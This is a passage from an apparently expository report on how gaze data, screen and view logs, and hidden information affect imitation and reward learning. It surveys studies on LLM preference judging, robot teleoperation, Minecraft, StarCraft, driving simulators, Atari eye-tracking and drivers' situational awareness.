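Here tᵢ is the predicted reading time for piece i. The shares add up to R, so each answer keeps the same total reward, but more of the credit or blame goes to the nouns and verbs that people read for longer. Training leveled off after about 22 steps instead of 41 with one language model, and after 31 instead of 53 with another. Final quality, as measured by a different reward model, was about the same. Predicted gaze sped up training but added no information about what the judges wanted.

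### What judges do with their eyes

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the gaze of 24 people as they read pairs of answers from OASST1. The readers spent more time per word on the answers they rejected than on those they preferred. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it runs against the rule that people look longer at what they value more. A reader may slow down because a sentence is confusing or wrong.

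The result depends on measuring time per word, because the preferred answers were longer and could take more total time to read. The preference labels came from the dataset's original raters, so they didn't always match the preferences of the readers whose eyes were tracked. The difference remained in the pairs on which all three readers agreed. For those pairs, reading times predicted by software showed no significant difference, so a reward model that uses synthetic gaze would largely miss this pattern.

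In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people choose between AI-generated images. People looked longer at the image they chose, for an average of 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13 for the other. A simple statistical model predicted 68 percent of their choices from gaze data that excluded the last place they looked. That last look alone predicted 76 percent of choices, because people's eyes tend to settle on an image in the second before they choose it. Gaze in that final second therefore adds little information beyond the choice itself.

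People also switched their gaze between the images more often when they were less sure, at 0.38 times a second with low confidence and 0.31 with high confidence. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for always guessing that the person was less sure. In the Bayesian formula from the ladle experiment, the number of switches could help set c, which controls how much weight the learner gives each choice, without assuming whether people look longer at things they like or dislike.

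Recorded gaze could also help identify judgments that people made without reading everything. The readers of the OASST1 answers never fixated on about half of the words, though they could have read many of them in peripheral vision. But if a judge's eyes never went near the last paragraph of an answer, and that paragraph contained a serious error, a learner shouldn't readily infer that the judge accepted the error. Predicted gaze can't show this, because the software would assign reading times to the last paragraph whether or not the judge looked at it.

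## Recording or restricting the view the demonstrator had

Some researchers record what was on a demonstrator's screen, or decide in advance what will be on it. This limits what the demonstrator could have newly seen, but doesn't establish what they noticed. For example, if a judge's screen never displayed the last paragraph of an answer, researchers can tell without an eye tracker that the judge didn't read it.

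Information theory makes the limit precise. Suppose a robot operator thinks a cup is equally likely to be upright or on its side. Finding out would give the operator one *bit* of information. If the camera image on the screen doesn't include the cup, the operator gets no information about it from the image. If the image is so grainy that it suggests the right answer only 90 percent of the time, it carries

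1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

and the operator gets between 0 and 0.53 bits, depending on how carefully they look. In general, let W be the state of the world, V everything the screen has displayed and N what the operator noticed on it. Then

I(W; N) ≤ I(W; V)

where I is the average amount of information that one thing carries about another. This holds as long as the operator learns about W only through the screen. The limit is on information and not on confidence, so an operator who has seen nothing of the cup may still be sure, wrongly, that it is upright.

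### One camera at a time

GazeAct comes close to providing such a record because it logs which single camera was on the operator's screen. Each of the 20 operators demonstrated 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or putting a pill in a pill case, 15 times each, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each. An electrical pulse marks the start and end of every trial for both the eye tracker and the robot, and synchronized clocks match each gaze sample to the nearest camera frame. The view log also needs accurate timing, because an error of half a second just after a camera switch would pair the operator's gaze with an image that was no longer on the screen.

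Pani and colleagues used the operator's gaze to train a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The network divides its attention among patches of each image according to the instruction. Training penalizes the network for paying too little attention to patches where the operator looked, using the same formula as CGL, the gaze loss from the Atari experiments. The robot needs no gaze data after training.

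The researchers ran each trained robot 100 times on each of 18 tasks. In half of the trials they moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. Training with gaze raised average success from 48.1 to 58.6 percent, gaining 11 points in the standard trials and 10 in the altered ones. Success rose on every task, by between 3 points for hammering a nail and 25 points for putting a cup on a plate. A 3-point difference could easily be chance with 100 trials, but the average comes from 1,800 trials for each method.

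On six of the tasks, they also varied the weight of the penalty and replaced the recorded gaze with other targets for the network's attention:

| Target for the network's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Recorded gaze, 10 times the weight | 58.0% |
| Recorded gaze, 10,000 times the weight | 38.0% |
| Machine-made gaze map | 67.2% |
| Center of the image | 55.5% |
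| All patches equally | 49.5% |

These six tasks favor gaze, which added 14 points here but fewer than 9 on average in the other twelve. The central and uniform targets did worse than no target, so adding a penalty on attention is not enough to produce the gain. The machine-made map added 7.7 points, just over half as much as recorded gaze. Pani and colleagues describe the map as the output of a saliency estimator, software that marks eye-catching regions, but the software they cite predicts where people look in video from head-worn cameras. The map therefore already reflects general patterns in where people look. The remaining 6.3 points are a better estimate than the full 14 of what these operators' own gaze added, though a predictor designed for wrist cameras might have narrowed the gap.

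The views from the two wrist cameras weren't on the operator's screen, so the gaze maps that the system copied to them don't record what the operator saw. These maps are also less reliable as training targets. Transferring a gaze point worked for 79.4 percent of left wrist targets and 71.0 percent of right wrist targets. In the remaining cases the system used the center of the image, which was harmful when the researchers used it as the only target. In a manual check of 300 frames, the transferred points were off by an average of 1.36 patches. The training that produced the gains included the copied maps, but the researchers didn't test it without them, so the maps' contribution is unknown.

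Gaze can help even when it comes from someone who isn't performing the task. Pani and colleagues tracked the gaze of people who only watched demonstrations of LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated set of tasks, and success rose from 57.9 to 69.6 percent. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* used only software-predicted gaze on the same tasks and reports a rise from 85.9 to 95.5 percent. It also reports that a very heavy gaze penalty lowered average success over four sets of tasks from 82 to 41.6 percent. The two LIBERO-Spatial results started from very different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show whether viewers' gaze is better than predicted gaze.

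In all of these experiments, the trained robot receives every camera image, and nobody uses the view log to interpret the operator's actions. A learner trying to infer the reward could use the log this way. Suppose the operator's screen shows the left wrist camera, and the operator drags a towel across a pill that is visible only from the top camera. A learner with just the three videos might infer that the operator doesn't mind spilling pills. With the view log, it could check whether the top camera had been on the screen at any time since the pill appeared, and if not, treat the spill as an accident. Camera switches are informative too, because the operator chose them. Someone who switches to the top camera just before putting down a cup probably wanted to know where the plate was.

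### How the equipment changes where people look

Logging the view usually means the demonstrator works through a screen or a headset, which can change their gaze. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* tested this with 16 people who moved a fork or spoon to a cup or a knife rest. Eight of them used their bare hands, a hand-held robot gripper, a robot arm they moved directly, and a pair of robot arms in which the second copied the first from a distance. The other eight always used their bare hands but saw the table either directly or through a headset that showed it from their own viewpoint or from above. For each attempt, the researchers calculated whether the person's gaze was closer on average to the relevant object or to the hand or gripper.

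People's gaze was closer to the object in fewer attempts with the paired arms than with bare hands, both when picking up and when placing. The view from above had a similar effect compared with the headset's normal view. The researchers attribute the result for the paired arms to people having to keep watching a distant gripper because they can't feel it. Asking people to look at the object and its destination made them do so more often with every device. This is a problem for a learner that treats gaze as a sign of what someone wants, because the person may only be following the instruction.

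The researchers then tested how these differences affect training. Every robot learned from the same demonstrations, made with the paired arms. For each device, the researchers trained software to predict the gaze of people who used it, and applied the predictions to those demonstrations. During training, they kept the image clear around the predicted gaze point and blended the rest with an artificial pattern. Each success rate below comes from 16 trials:

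| Source of gaze | Pick | Place | Pick, with distractors | Place, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Bare hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| One arm, moved directly | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Paired arms | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The demonstrators had used the paired arms, so gaze from people using that device should best match where the demonstrators looked. That gaze gave the worst results in the table, while gaze from people using their bare hands gave the best. A gaze map can therefore be good for training but a poor record of the demonstrator's gaze, or the other way around.

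The researchers suggest that looks at the gripper add little because the robot already knows where its gripper is from its joint sensors. They also point out that gaze is harder to predict when it moves among several things. GazeAct's operators also used remote arms, but their gaze did help. I suspect the difference comes mostly from the training method. GazeAct's light penalty on attention leaves the whole image available to the robot, whereas in this study a gaze point predicted on the gripper could obscure the cup.

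### Giving the demonstrator and the robot the same view

Some systems give the operator and the robot a single shared view, which avoids the problem of cameras whose views the operator can't see. In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) put a camera on a robot's movable neck, and operators wearing a headset steered it by moving their heads. The operators used no other camera for tasks such as opening a bag, looking inside and taking out an object.

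When the researchers trained a robot on the head camera plus two wrist cameras that the operators had not used, average success fell by about 18 percentage points compared with the head camera alone. They had expected the extra views to help if they contained anything useful. They argue that the head camera already showed everything the task required, while the wrist images were often blocked and added irrelevant detail that the network could mistakenly rely on. The tests had only 10 or 20 trials per task, but they suggest that recording more views does not necessarily make a demonstration better.

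Even in this system, the robot's camera image differs from what the operator saw. A robot's neck moves more slowly than a person's head, and the delay can cause motion sickness. The headset therefore draws its own picture from a three-dimensional model of the scene. This picture follows the operator's head in less than 7 milliseconds, while the real camera catches up. It can have gaps where the camera hasn't yet pointed. An exact view log would have to store the headset's picture as well as the camera's video.

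*ActiveUMI* (2025) describes a system that records the position and direction of the operator's headset and treats head movements as the operator's visual attention. This overstates what the record contains, because the headset's direction determines what is in view, but the eyes can move within that view.

Recording head movements is still worthwhile, because choosing a view is part of the skill. In *HALOMI* (2026), a humanoid robot learned from people to move its head as well as its hands. When the researchers disabled its neck, the robot's success rate at putting a towel in a basket fell from 80 to 10 percent. It could often still pick up the towel, but it couldn't turn its head to find the basket.

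### Hiding information on purpose

Researchers can also remove something from the demonstrator's view and see how the behavior changes. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) does this with a maze game and a task in which operators use a robot to push pegs into matching holes. In the maze, some players saw the whole layout and others saw only the area next to their character. Those with the limited view took 51.6 steps on average, compared with 28.6 for the others, because they had to search. In the peg task, software covered the hole in the live camera image, and operators needed between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many steps, depending on the peg's shape.

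The learner trained on the uncovered images in both cases, so only the demonstrators' behavior differed. This is the opposite of the maze experiment described at the start of the report, in which the demonstrator knew where the goal was and the learner never saw anyone search for it. In one comparison, the robots learned from demonstrations with a square and a star, and the researchers then tested them on two new shapes:

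| Demonstrator's view | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate visual noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Severe visual noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole covered | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

An operator who can see the hole turns the peg to the right angle and pushes it in, which teaches the robot the correct angle for a square or a star but not what to do with an ellipse. If the hole is hidden, the operator has to feel around for the fit, and that method works for any shape. With severe noise, the operators themselves succeeded in only 58 percent of attempts, so the robot had less to learn from.

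Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learner falls short of the best possible performance on new tasks. One term in it grows with

√(I / m)

where m is the number of different tasks demonstrated and I is how much information the demonstrator's internal picture of the situation contains about which task it is. Halving I therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The bound also has a term for the mistakes that demonstrators make because they see less, which is why hiding too much backfires.

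These recordings could mislead a reward learner if they didn't note what the researchers had hidden from the demonstrator. The stored images show a hole in plain view and a person who takes a long time to put a peg in it. A learner that assumed the person could see the hole might infer that they enjoyed tapping the peg against the board. If the log includes the mask, the learner can interpret the tapping as a sensible way to search for the hole.

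### What game recordings keep

Video games seem ideal for view logs because software draws everything on the player's screen. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play Minecraft while a program recorded the game's video and their key presses and mouse movements. Players could not change the field of view or the size of the menus, which makes it easier to know what each player had on screen. The researchers based their results on about 4,500 hours of this play.

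The recorder reduced each image from 1,280 by 760 pixels to 640 by 360, about a quarter of the original pixels. The learner then received images of 128 by 128, less than 2 percent of the original. This is enough to make out the game's menus, but a player might react to a distant creature that is only a few pixels wide on the full screen and is missing from the learner's version.

Brightness matters as well, because the players used the game's darkest setting and the researchers tested the learner at a brighter one. A player's view reconstructed at the brighter setting might show a monster in a cave where the player saw only a dark wall. The saved video is therefore better evidence than a view rebuilt later from the state of the game, unless the reconstruction uses the player's own settings.

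StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies on a large map, is harder to log because it hides information in two ways. A player sees enemy units only where their own units can see them, and the rest of the map is under what players call the *fog of war*. The player also looks at the map through a movable camera that covers a small part of it, with a small overview map, the *minimap*, for the rest. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, describe software that extracts these views from recorded games. What a player could have seen of an enemy depends on both:

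| Position of the enemy unit | What was available to the player |
|---|---|
| In the fog | No current sight of the unit |
| Visible to the player's units but outside the camera | A mark on the minimap |
| Visible to the player's units and inside the camera | The unit itself, with its type and health |

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) used about 1.4 million recorded games between people to train programs to play StarCraft II. The data include one map of the area visible to the player's units and another of the area covered by the camera, and they omit some details of enemy units outside the camera's view. If a player leaves a base undefended while an enemy army approaches out of sight of the player's units, a learner can tell that the player could not see the army at that moment.

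This data still doesn't exactly match the player's view. The real game draws the map in perspective, so the player sees more of the far end than of the near end. The software that Vinyals and colleagues released uses a flat view from directly above, which covers slightly too little at the far end and slightly too much at the near end, so it can't fully represent some of the players' clicks. The missing area at the far end matters for the upper limit because a learner that took the flat view as complete could conclude that a player hadn't seen a unit that was displayed at the far edge of the screen.

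Mathieu and colleagues also keep only the moments when the player acted, which shortens a game by a factor of about 12. One step of the game takes 45 milliseconds, so the moments they keep are roughly half a second apart on average. An enemy scout that crosses the edge of the screen between two actions may not be in the training data. A researcher who wants to know what the player saw would need the full replay, which still covers those steps.

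### A driving expert that sees through vans

Many programs that drive in the CARLA simulator learn from an expert program instead of from people. The expert reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, while the learner gets only camera images and other sensor data. If a pedestrian were hidden behind a parked van, the expert would brake, but the learner's recording would show the car stopping for no visible reason. A learner that copies the expert's actions could learn to stop for parked vans, and one that infers a reward function from those actions could infer a penalty for passing them.

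A demonstrator can also have information that the learner's sensors miss, the reverse of the case in which the car's sensor detected a pedestrian and the human driver didn't. To reduce such mismatches, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricts what an existing expert can use. The restricted expert ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, taking weather and time of day into account, and responds only to traffic lights that the camera could show. It follows the typical speed of nearby traffic as well as the posted limit, because the learner may not have seen the sign.

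Some of the other changes are about precision. The original expert has access to exact speeds, so it can pass very close to other cars without hitting them, which is dangerous for a learner that has to estimate those speeds from images. The new expert brakes for visible hazards nearby, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns at a junction.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the new expert first and then improved the learner in two further steps. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other violations. Each is an average over three trained models:

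| Setup | Routes of about 2 km | Routes of about 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert and learner | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Restricted expert | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Learner also combines its destination with the scene earlier | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Learner also gets three points on the route instead of one | 42.13 | 89.29 |

The restricted expert accounts for about 59 percent of the total gain on the long routes and about a quarter on the short ones. The last two steps give the learner better information about where the expert was heading, rather than addressing hidden pedestrians. A recording can leave out that information too.

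A later, restricted version of the expert scored 73 on the long routes, the same as the original, and 96.8 on the short ones, compared with 97.0 for the original. The original expert's extra information therefore did little to improve its driving, even though it made the expert much harder to copy.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of hiding road users and driving more cautiously, because the researchers made both changes at once. The difference would matter for reward learning, because an expert that leaves more room at junctions could be unsure of the other car's speed or could consider a collision worse, much like the pessimist and the optimist, who have different priors and costs. Nguyen and colleagues also leave open whether their approach would work for human demonstrators.

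A researcher can inspect a programmed expert's rules to find out how it uses each input, but people have no such rules to inspect. Giving a human driver the learner's camera view removes one source of hidden information, though the driver may still ignore half of the image or act on something that was never in it.

### Knowledge from outside the current view

When demonstrators know about something that isn't on the screen, it is most often because they remember it. StarCraft players send units to look at an enemy base and may use what they find much later. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tasks, the operator first has to find a lime and will remember which places they have already checked. The robot that learned from these demonstrations had no such memory, so it could search the same place again. A view log can explain what a person remembers only if it goes back to when they saw it, as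 with the driver who watched a pedestrian walk behind the van.

Zisselman and colleagues also changed the robot's starting position on each attempt so that the operator couldn't use memory to get around the mask. Otherwise, an operator who had already found the angle of a covered hole could have repeated the same movement.

A screen recording also leaves out sound. StarCraft players hear cues about events in the game, but the software from Vinyals and colleagues passes on only important notifications, not the sound. The Minecraft recorder saves images, actions and the state of the game, but Baker and colleagues list no audio. If a player hears a monster behind them and turns around, the recording shows them reacting to a monster that had not been on the screen. Touch can have the same effect when an operator holding the gripper feels an object slip. The upper limit from the start of this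 section applies only if the log includes every channel through which the demonstrator could learn something.

Prior knowledge is as much of a problem here as it was with the driver. Baker and colleagues hired players without requiring Minecraft experience. An experienced player who digs straight down may be looking for diamonds, which are deep underground, while a beginner with the same screen may be digging at random. A researcher can't distinguish the two from the view log, but might be able to with a questionnaire or a record of their earlier games.

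Inattention causes the opposite problem, because the information was on the screen but the player didn't use it. Suppose a mark appears on the StarCraft minimap as an enemy approaches a player's base, and the player carries on with a battle elsewhere. The player may have decided the battle mattered more, or may not have noticed the mark. The replay would be identical in both cases. An eye tracker could show whether the player looked at the minimap, but not whether they noticed the mark.

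## How much of players' decisions the point of gaze explains

A StarCraft player who never looks directly at the minimap may still react to a mark on it, because people also take in information from outside the point of gaze. A learner that treats the point of gaze as all the player saw will misjudge what the player knew. In *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, Krauss and Yairi (2026) tried to measure how much this peripheral information matters in the 20 games of Atari-HEAD, a dataset of eye-tracked play used in several of the imitation experiments.

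### Six networks with different inputs

Krauss and Yairi trained networks to predict which of 18 joystick actions the player took at each moment. Every network received the part of the picture within about 6 degrees of the gaze point, in two consecutive frames. The researchers added or withheld three other inputs. The first was the periphery, meaning the rest of the picture. They withheld it by replacing it with an average frame, which keeps fixed scenery but erases most moving objects. The second was a set of gaze maps, made from the eye tracker's data with four amounts of blur. The third was the recent past, meaning the same inputs from 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 seconds earlier.

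This gave six networks. The researchers left out the two combinations with neither periphery nor gaze maps, because a picture showing only a window around the gaze point already reveals where the player was looking.

Players repeat some actions so often that always guessing the commonest one is right much of the time. The researchers therefore measured each loss of accuracy against what the network had achieved beyond that guess:

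drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy of the commonest guess)

Suppose the commonest action makes up 40 percent of a recording, and a network's accuracy falls from 70 to 60 percent when it loses the periphery. The drop is 10/30, or 33 percent. These are the medians across the 20 games:

| Input removed | Other inputs the network kept | Median drop |
|---|---|---|
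| Periphery | Gaze maps and past | 35.27% |
| Periphery | Gaze maps | 43.90% |
| Gaze maps | Periphery and past | 2.11% |
| Gaze maps | Periphery | 2.76% |
| Past | Periphery and gaze maps | 1.52% |
| Past | Periphery | 1.94% |
| Past | Gaze maps | 15.51% |

Removing the periphery lowered accuracy in all 20 games, but adding gaze maps to a network that already had the periphery and the past made its predictions worse in five games. Krauss and Yairi suggest this may be because they used the same training settings for every game.

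The inputs overlap, so the drops can't be added up or read as shares of the players' decisions. Information about the past helps a network without the periphery ten times as much as it helps one with every input, since much of what was on the screen a second ago is still there.

### How much a small window contains

The small drop for gaze maps measures what the maps add for a network that already has the whole picture, so it doesn't mean that where a player looks is unimportant. Gaze can be predicted well from the picture itself. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, who made the recordings, trained software to predict gaze from four frames, and it scored 0.97 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

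The networks without the periphery are better evidence of how much information lies near the gaze point. The screen was 44.6 by 28.5 degrees, so a circle with a radius of 6 degrees covers about 9 percent of it. With only that area, gaze maps and information about the past, the median network kept about 65 percent of its accuracy above the baseline of always guessing the most common action. The networks would keep some of this accuracy wherever the circle was placed. A randomly placed circle would show how much, but none of the six networks had one.

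### The player under the shield

To find out when each input matters, Krauss and Yairi recorded the probability that each of the six networks gave to the player's actual action at each moment. They then used software to sort the moments into five groups by the similarity of their six probabilities.

In the largest group, with 32.5 percent of moments, the networks did well even without the periphery. In another group, with 23 percent, the networks with the periphery gave the correct action a probability of about 85 percent, while those without it gave less than 40 percent. One moment in this second group comes from Space Invaders, where the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at aliens above. The player was looking at the aliens while the cannon sat under a shield, which would have blocked a shot. All four networks with the periphery correctly predicted that the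 player would move right, while the two without it predicted that the player would fire.

A learner inferring the reward could make a similar mistake. If it assumed that the player knew only about the area around the gaze point, moving away would look like passing up a clear shot, perhaps because the player didn't care much about hitting aliens. The move makes sense if the player also knew about the shield.

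The groups are only roughly separated. They scored 0.38 overall on a scale where 1 means complete separation and values near 0 mean overlap, and two of them scored only 0.10 and 0.08. One of these two contains moments that the networks predicted better without the periphery. Krauss and Yairi interpret these moments as decisions driven by the player's intent. But grouping moments by how well each network predicted them will also pick out cases where the networks with less information happened to guess right.

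### Whether the players used the periphery too

A network's use of the periphery doesn't prove that the player used it. One reason is that removing the periphery often removes the player's own character, which Atari players rarely look at, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. The character's movement between two consecutive frames can reveal which key the player was pressing, and Zhang, Walshe and colleagues noticed that players often hold a key down until they reach a subgoal. A network could therefore predict the next action by inferring the last one, as in the copycat problem, whereas players don't need peripheral vision to know which key they are holding. Krauss and Yairi withheld the past actions themselves, but they accept that earlier images may still reveal some of them.

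Memory is another reason. The Space Invaders player might have seen the shield in peripheral vision, or might have looked at it two seconds earlier and remembered it. A network that receives the whole current frame gets the shield's position either way, so the comparison may count remembered information as peripheral vision. Krauss and Yairi therefore consider the 15.51 percent drop the most informative figure on the influence of past information. That figure may be too low, because players can make many fixations in 2.25 seconds and the network receives windows from only three earlier moments. The pauses in Atari-HEAD also gave players more chance to remember things than at full speed.

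Guo and colleagues describe a case where memory seems to matter. They trained game-playing programs that gave different weights to distant rewards, then blurred parts of the screen to see which parts affected each one. Programs that gave distant rewards more weight responded to things like the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, where the submarine must surface for air. People rarely look at such things, which the researchers attribute to players keeping them in memory and checking them only occasionally. A reward learner that relied on looking time would give oxygen little weight, although running out costs the player a life.

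The recordings come from only four players, so they can't show how much people differ. Krauss and Yairi also had no network that received the periphery without the center. Such a network would show how much the periphery predicts by itself, but not what the players noticed.

Experiments that hide part of a person's view are more direct. David, Beitner and Võ (2021), in *The importance of peripheral vision when searching 3D real-world scenes*, had 32 people look for objects in virtual rooms while a gray mask followed their eyes. When the mask left only a circle with a radius of 6 degrees around the point of gaze visible, people took about 3.1 seconds longer to first look at the target. Covering that circle instead added about 0.2 seconds, which could have been chance. With the center covered, people confirmed a target as quickly as usual if it was in a typical place, such as a toothbrush on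 a sink, but took longer if it was out of place, such as a gong in a bathroom. They could apparently recognize an expected object without seeing it sharply.

David and colleagues point out that the two masks removed very different amounts of the view. The headset showed about 90 by 90 degrees, so one mask removed roughly 1 percent of the view and the other removed the rest. The Atari comparison has a milder version of this problem, because hiding the periphery removes about 91 percent of the picture.

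In *The role of central and peripheral vision in expert decision-making*, Ryu, Abernethy and colleagues (2013) tested how people choose an action rather than how they search a room. They showed basketball clips to 11 skilled and 11 less skilled players, who judged whether the player with the ball should pass or drive to the basket. The skilled group was faster and more accurate whether players saw the full image, only the part in their central vision or only the part in their peripheral vision. The periphery alone must therefore have contained information that skilled players could use better than less skilled players could.

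Nobody has masked the view of the Atari-HEAD players in this way. Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *CR-Eyes*, with a program that receives one patch of the screen at a time and remembers the last four. When it could pause the game, it scored 619 in Asterix, while the best 15-minute score in Atari-HEAD is 135,000. The restricted view probably doesn't explain most of that gap, since an older program with the full screen scored only 6,012. But Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the lack of peripheral vision helps explain why their program looked in different places from people. For example, it often failed to look at approaching enemies.

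### Inferring attention from play

If gaze records leave out peripheral vision and memory, researchers could try to infer from players' actions what they attended to, as Krauss and Yairi (2025) do in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one network to select a small part of the picture and another to predict the player's action from it. During training, they replaced the rest of the picture with material from an unrelated moment of the game, so the first network had to select the parts needed to predict the action.

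They compared these maps with gaze maps that combined about three seconds of looking. When both kinds of map kept 16 percent of the picture, the maps derived from play led to more accurate predictions across six games. In Space Invaders, the maps derived from play included the shields and the aliens just above the cannon, while the gaze maps mostly covered the attacking aliens.

This comparison favors the maps derived from play because the researchers optimized them to predict actions. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge this but still conclude that the maps probably reflect the players' internal attention, including peripheral vision and memory. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker. The maps overlap with gaze 3.26 times as much as random maps would, but the figure is still 2.49 for maps made the same way from a program's play. A feature can also help predict an action without having influenced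 it. For example, the brake light on a dashboard helps predict braking, so this method could mark it as something the driver attended to if it appeared in her recordings.

The researchers also used both kinds of map to restrict what new programs received while learning to play. Compared with programs that received the full picture, those restricted by the maps derived from play scored about 10 percent higher on average, a difference that could be chance, and those restricted by gaze maps scored about half as much. Removing everything outside the gaze area is clearly harmful, at least with this all-or-nothing mask.

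Guo and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure that, like CGL, penalizes a program only for neglecting places where people look. They used it to study the moments just before programs lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the programs were more likely than usual to neglect those places, which suggests that they had failed to pick out an enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the programs responded to those places more than usual but still ran into the ghost, so the error was in the decision.

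A reward learner must also distinguish between human players who missed the ghost and those who misjudged the escape route, because these are different mistakes. Researchers can blur the ghost and measure whether a program's response changes, but they can't run this test on a person whose game is already over.

### Predicting an action and playing well

Gaze maps improved predictions by only 2 or 3 percent in the 2026 study, but gaze roughly doubled the average score in some imitation experiments. These results are compatible because the study measured how accurately a model predicted players' recorded decisions, while the experiments measured how well a model played the game.

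Zhang, Walshe and colleagues ran both tests on the same method, AGIL. On average, it raised the score by 115 percent but accuracy by only 7 percent. In Breakout, accuracy rose 1 percent and the score rose 1,138 percent. In Space Invaders, accuracy rose 9 percent and the score rose by less than half a percent.

Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani (2020), in *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games*, found a similar mismatch with a learner that can ignore gaze. The learner predicts a gaze map from recent frames, and a trained gate either passes the map on or blocks it. In Breakout, the gate usually stayed closed while the ball moved away from the paddle and opened as the ball came back.

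| Game | Moments with gate open | Accuracy, AGIL | Accuracy, gated | Score, AGIL | Score, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 36.8% | 53.2% | 62.1% | 410 | 608 |
| Breakout | 36.5% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Centipede | 36.9% | 62.8% | 57.4% | 12,099 | 13,023 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 26.6% | 67.8% | 68.1% | 1,008 | 1,258 |
| Phoenix | 22.7% | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3,503 | 4,905 |
| Seaquest | 6.8% | 50.5% | 37.0% | 233 | 305 |

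The gated learner predicted actions less accurately than AGIL in four games, but it scored higher in five. Its lead in Centipede could be chance, because the scores varied by more than 4,000 points between runs. A gate that opened at random did worse in every game. However, that gate was open about half the time, so it differed in both the amount of gaze it let through and the timing.

Breakout shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a learner plays. The plain clone predicted 79 percent of actions correctly and scored 1.8 points, while the gated learner predicted 59.5 percent and scored 7.1. Always guessing the most common action would have been right 80 percent of the time. Thammineni and colleagues explain that moving the paddle while the ball is rising does not affect the score, but every such movement counts toward accuracy. Several actions may also be equally good, and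 a learner that chooses a different one from the player is marked wrong.

A small gain in overall accuracy can accompany a large gain in catches. Suppose only 2 percent of moments decide whether the paddle catches the ball, and gaze raises a learner's success at those moments from 50 to 90 percent. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.8 percentage points (0.02 × 40), but the average number of catches before a miss rises from 1 to 9. That average is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a catch.

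Causal confusion widens the gap further. Krauss and Yairi tested their networks on held-out moments from the same recordings, where a misleading feature predicts the driver's actions as well as it did in training. A network that relies on the dashboard light will do very well on such a test, which leaves almost no room for the driver's gaze to improve its score. Gaze can help more once the network has to drive.

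The gains in play also don't require gaze to contain much information about the individual player. Both AGIL and the gated learner use gaze predicted from the game's frames, which can't add anything about what a particular player noticed. Krauss and Yairi used recorded gaze, which could have added such information, for example which of two identical enemies the player was dealing with, but the gain in the median game was only 2 or 3 percent.

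## Direct tests of what drivers noticed

Nobody asked the Atari players what they had noticed, so estimates of what they took in from peripheral vision depend on what a network could predict. Driving researchers often ask drivers directly. They call a driver's current knowledge of nearby road users and hazards *situational awareness*. They can measure it without an eye tracker, so they can check how well gaze reveals it.

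The term became popular in aviation. *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researcher Mica Endsley distinguished three levels of it: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean and anticipating what they will do. The tests below mostly cover the first level. A test of that level can show that a driver noticed a pedestrian at the curb, but not that she wrongly expected him to wait.

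### Ways of asking

In the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a driving simulation, hide the road users and ask the driver what was there. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (Zhu, Misu and colleagues, 2021) used answers from 44 people who steered along with a driving video. At each of eight pauses, the pedestrians and vehicles vanished from an intersection, and participants matched the ones they remembered to numbered places in the empty scene.

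A freeze gives a clear answer for one moment, but it doesn't show when the driver first noticed something. It also requires her to remember what she saw and where. If she noticed a car but puts it in the wrong place, she may be scored as unaware of it. To account for this, Zhu and colleagues noted which objects had crossed the border of an answer area in the last second before the freeze.

Researchers can't freeze a real street, but they can have the driver park and pick out pictures of the road users she has just met. Forgetting is a bigger problem with this method. Drivers can also press a button the moment they notice someone, which leaves them nothing to remember. Biswas and colleagues also describe two methods of questioning people while they work. Daze shows a driver on-screen questions about recent events, and SPAM uses spoken questions and records how quickly people answer.

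| Method | Likely biases |
|---|---|
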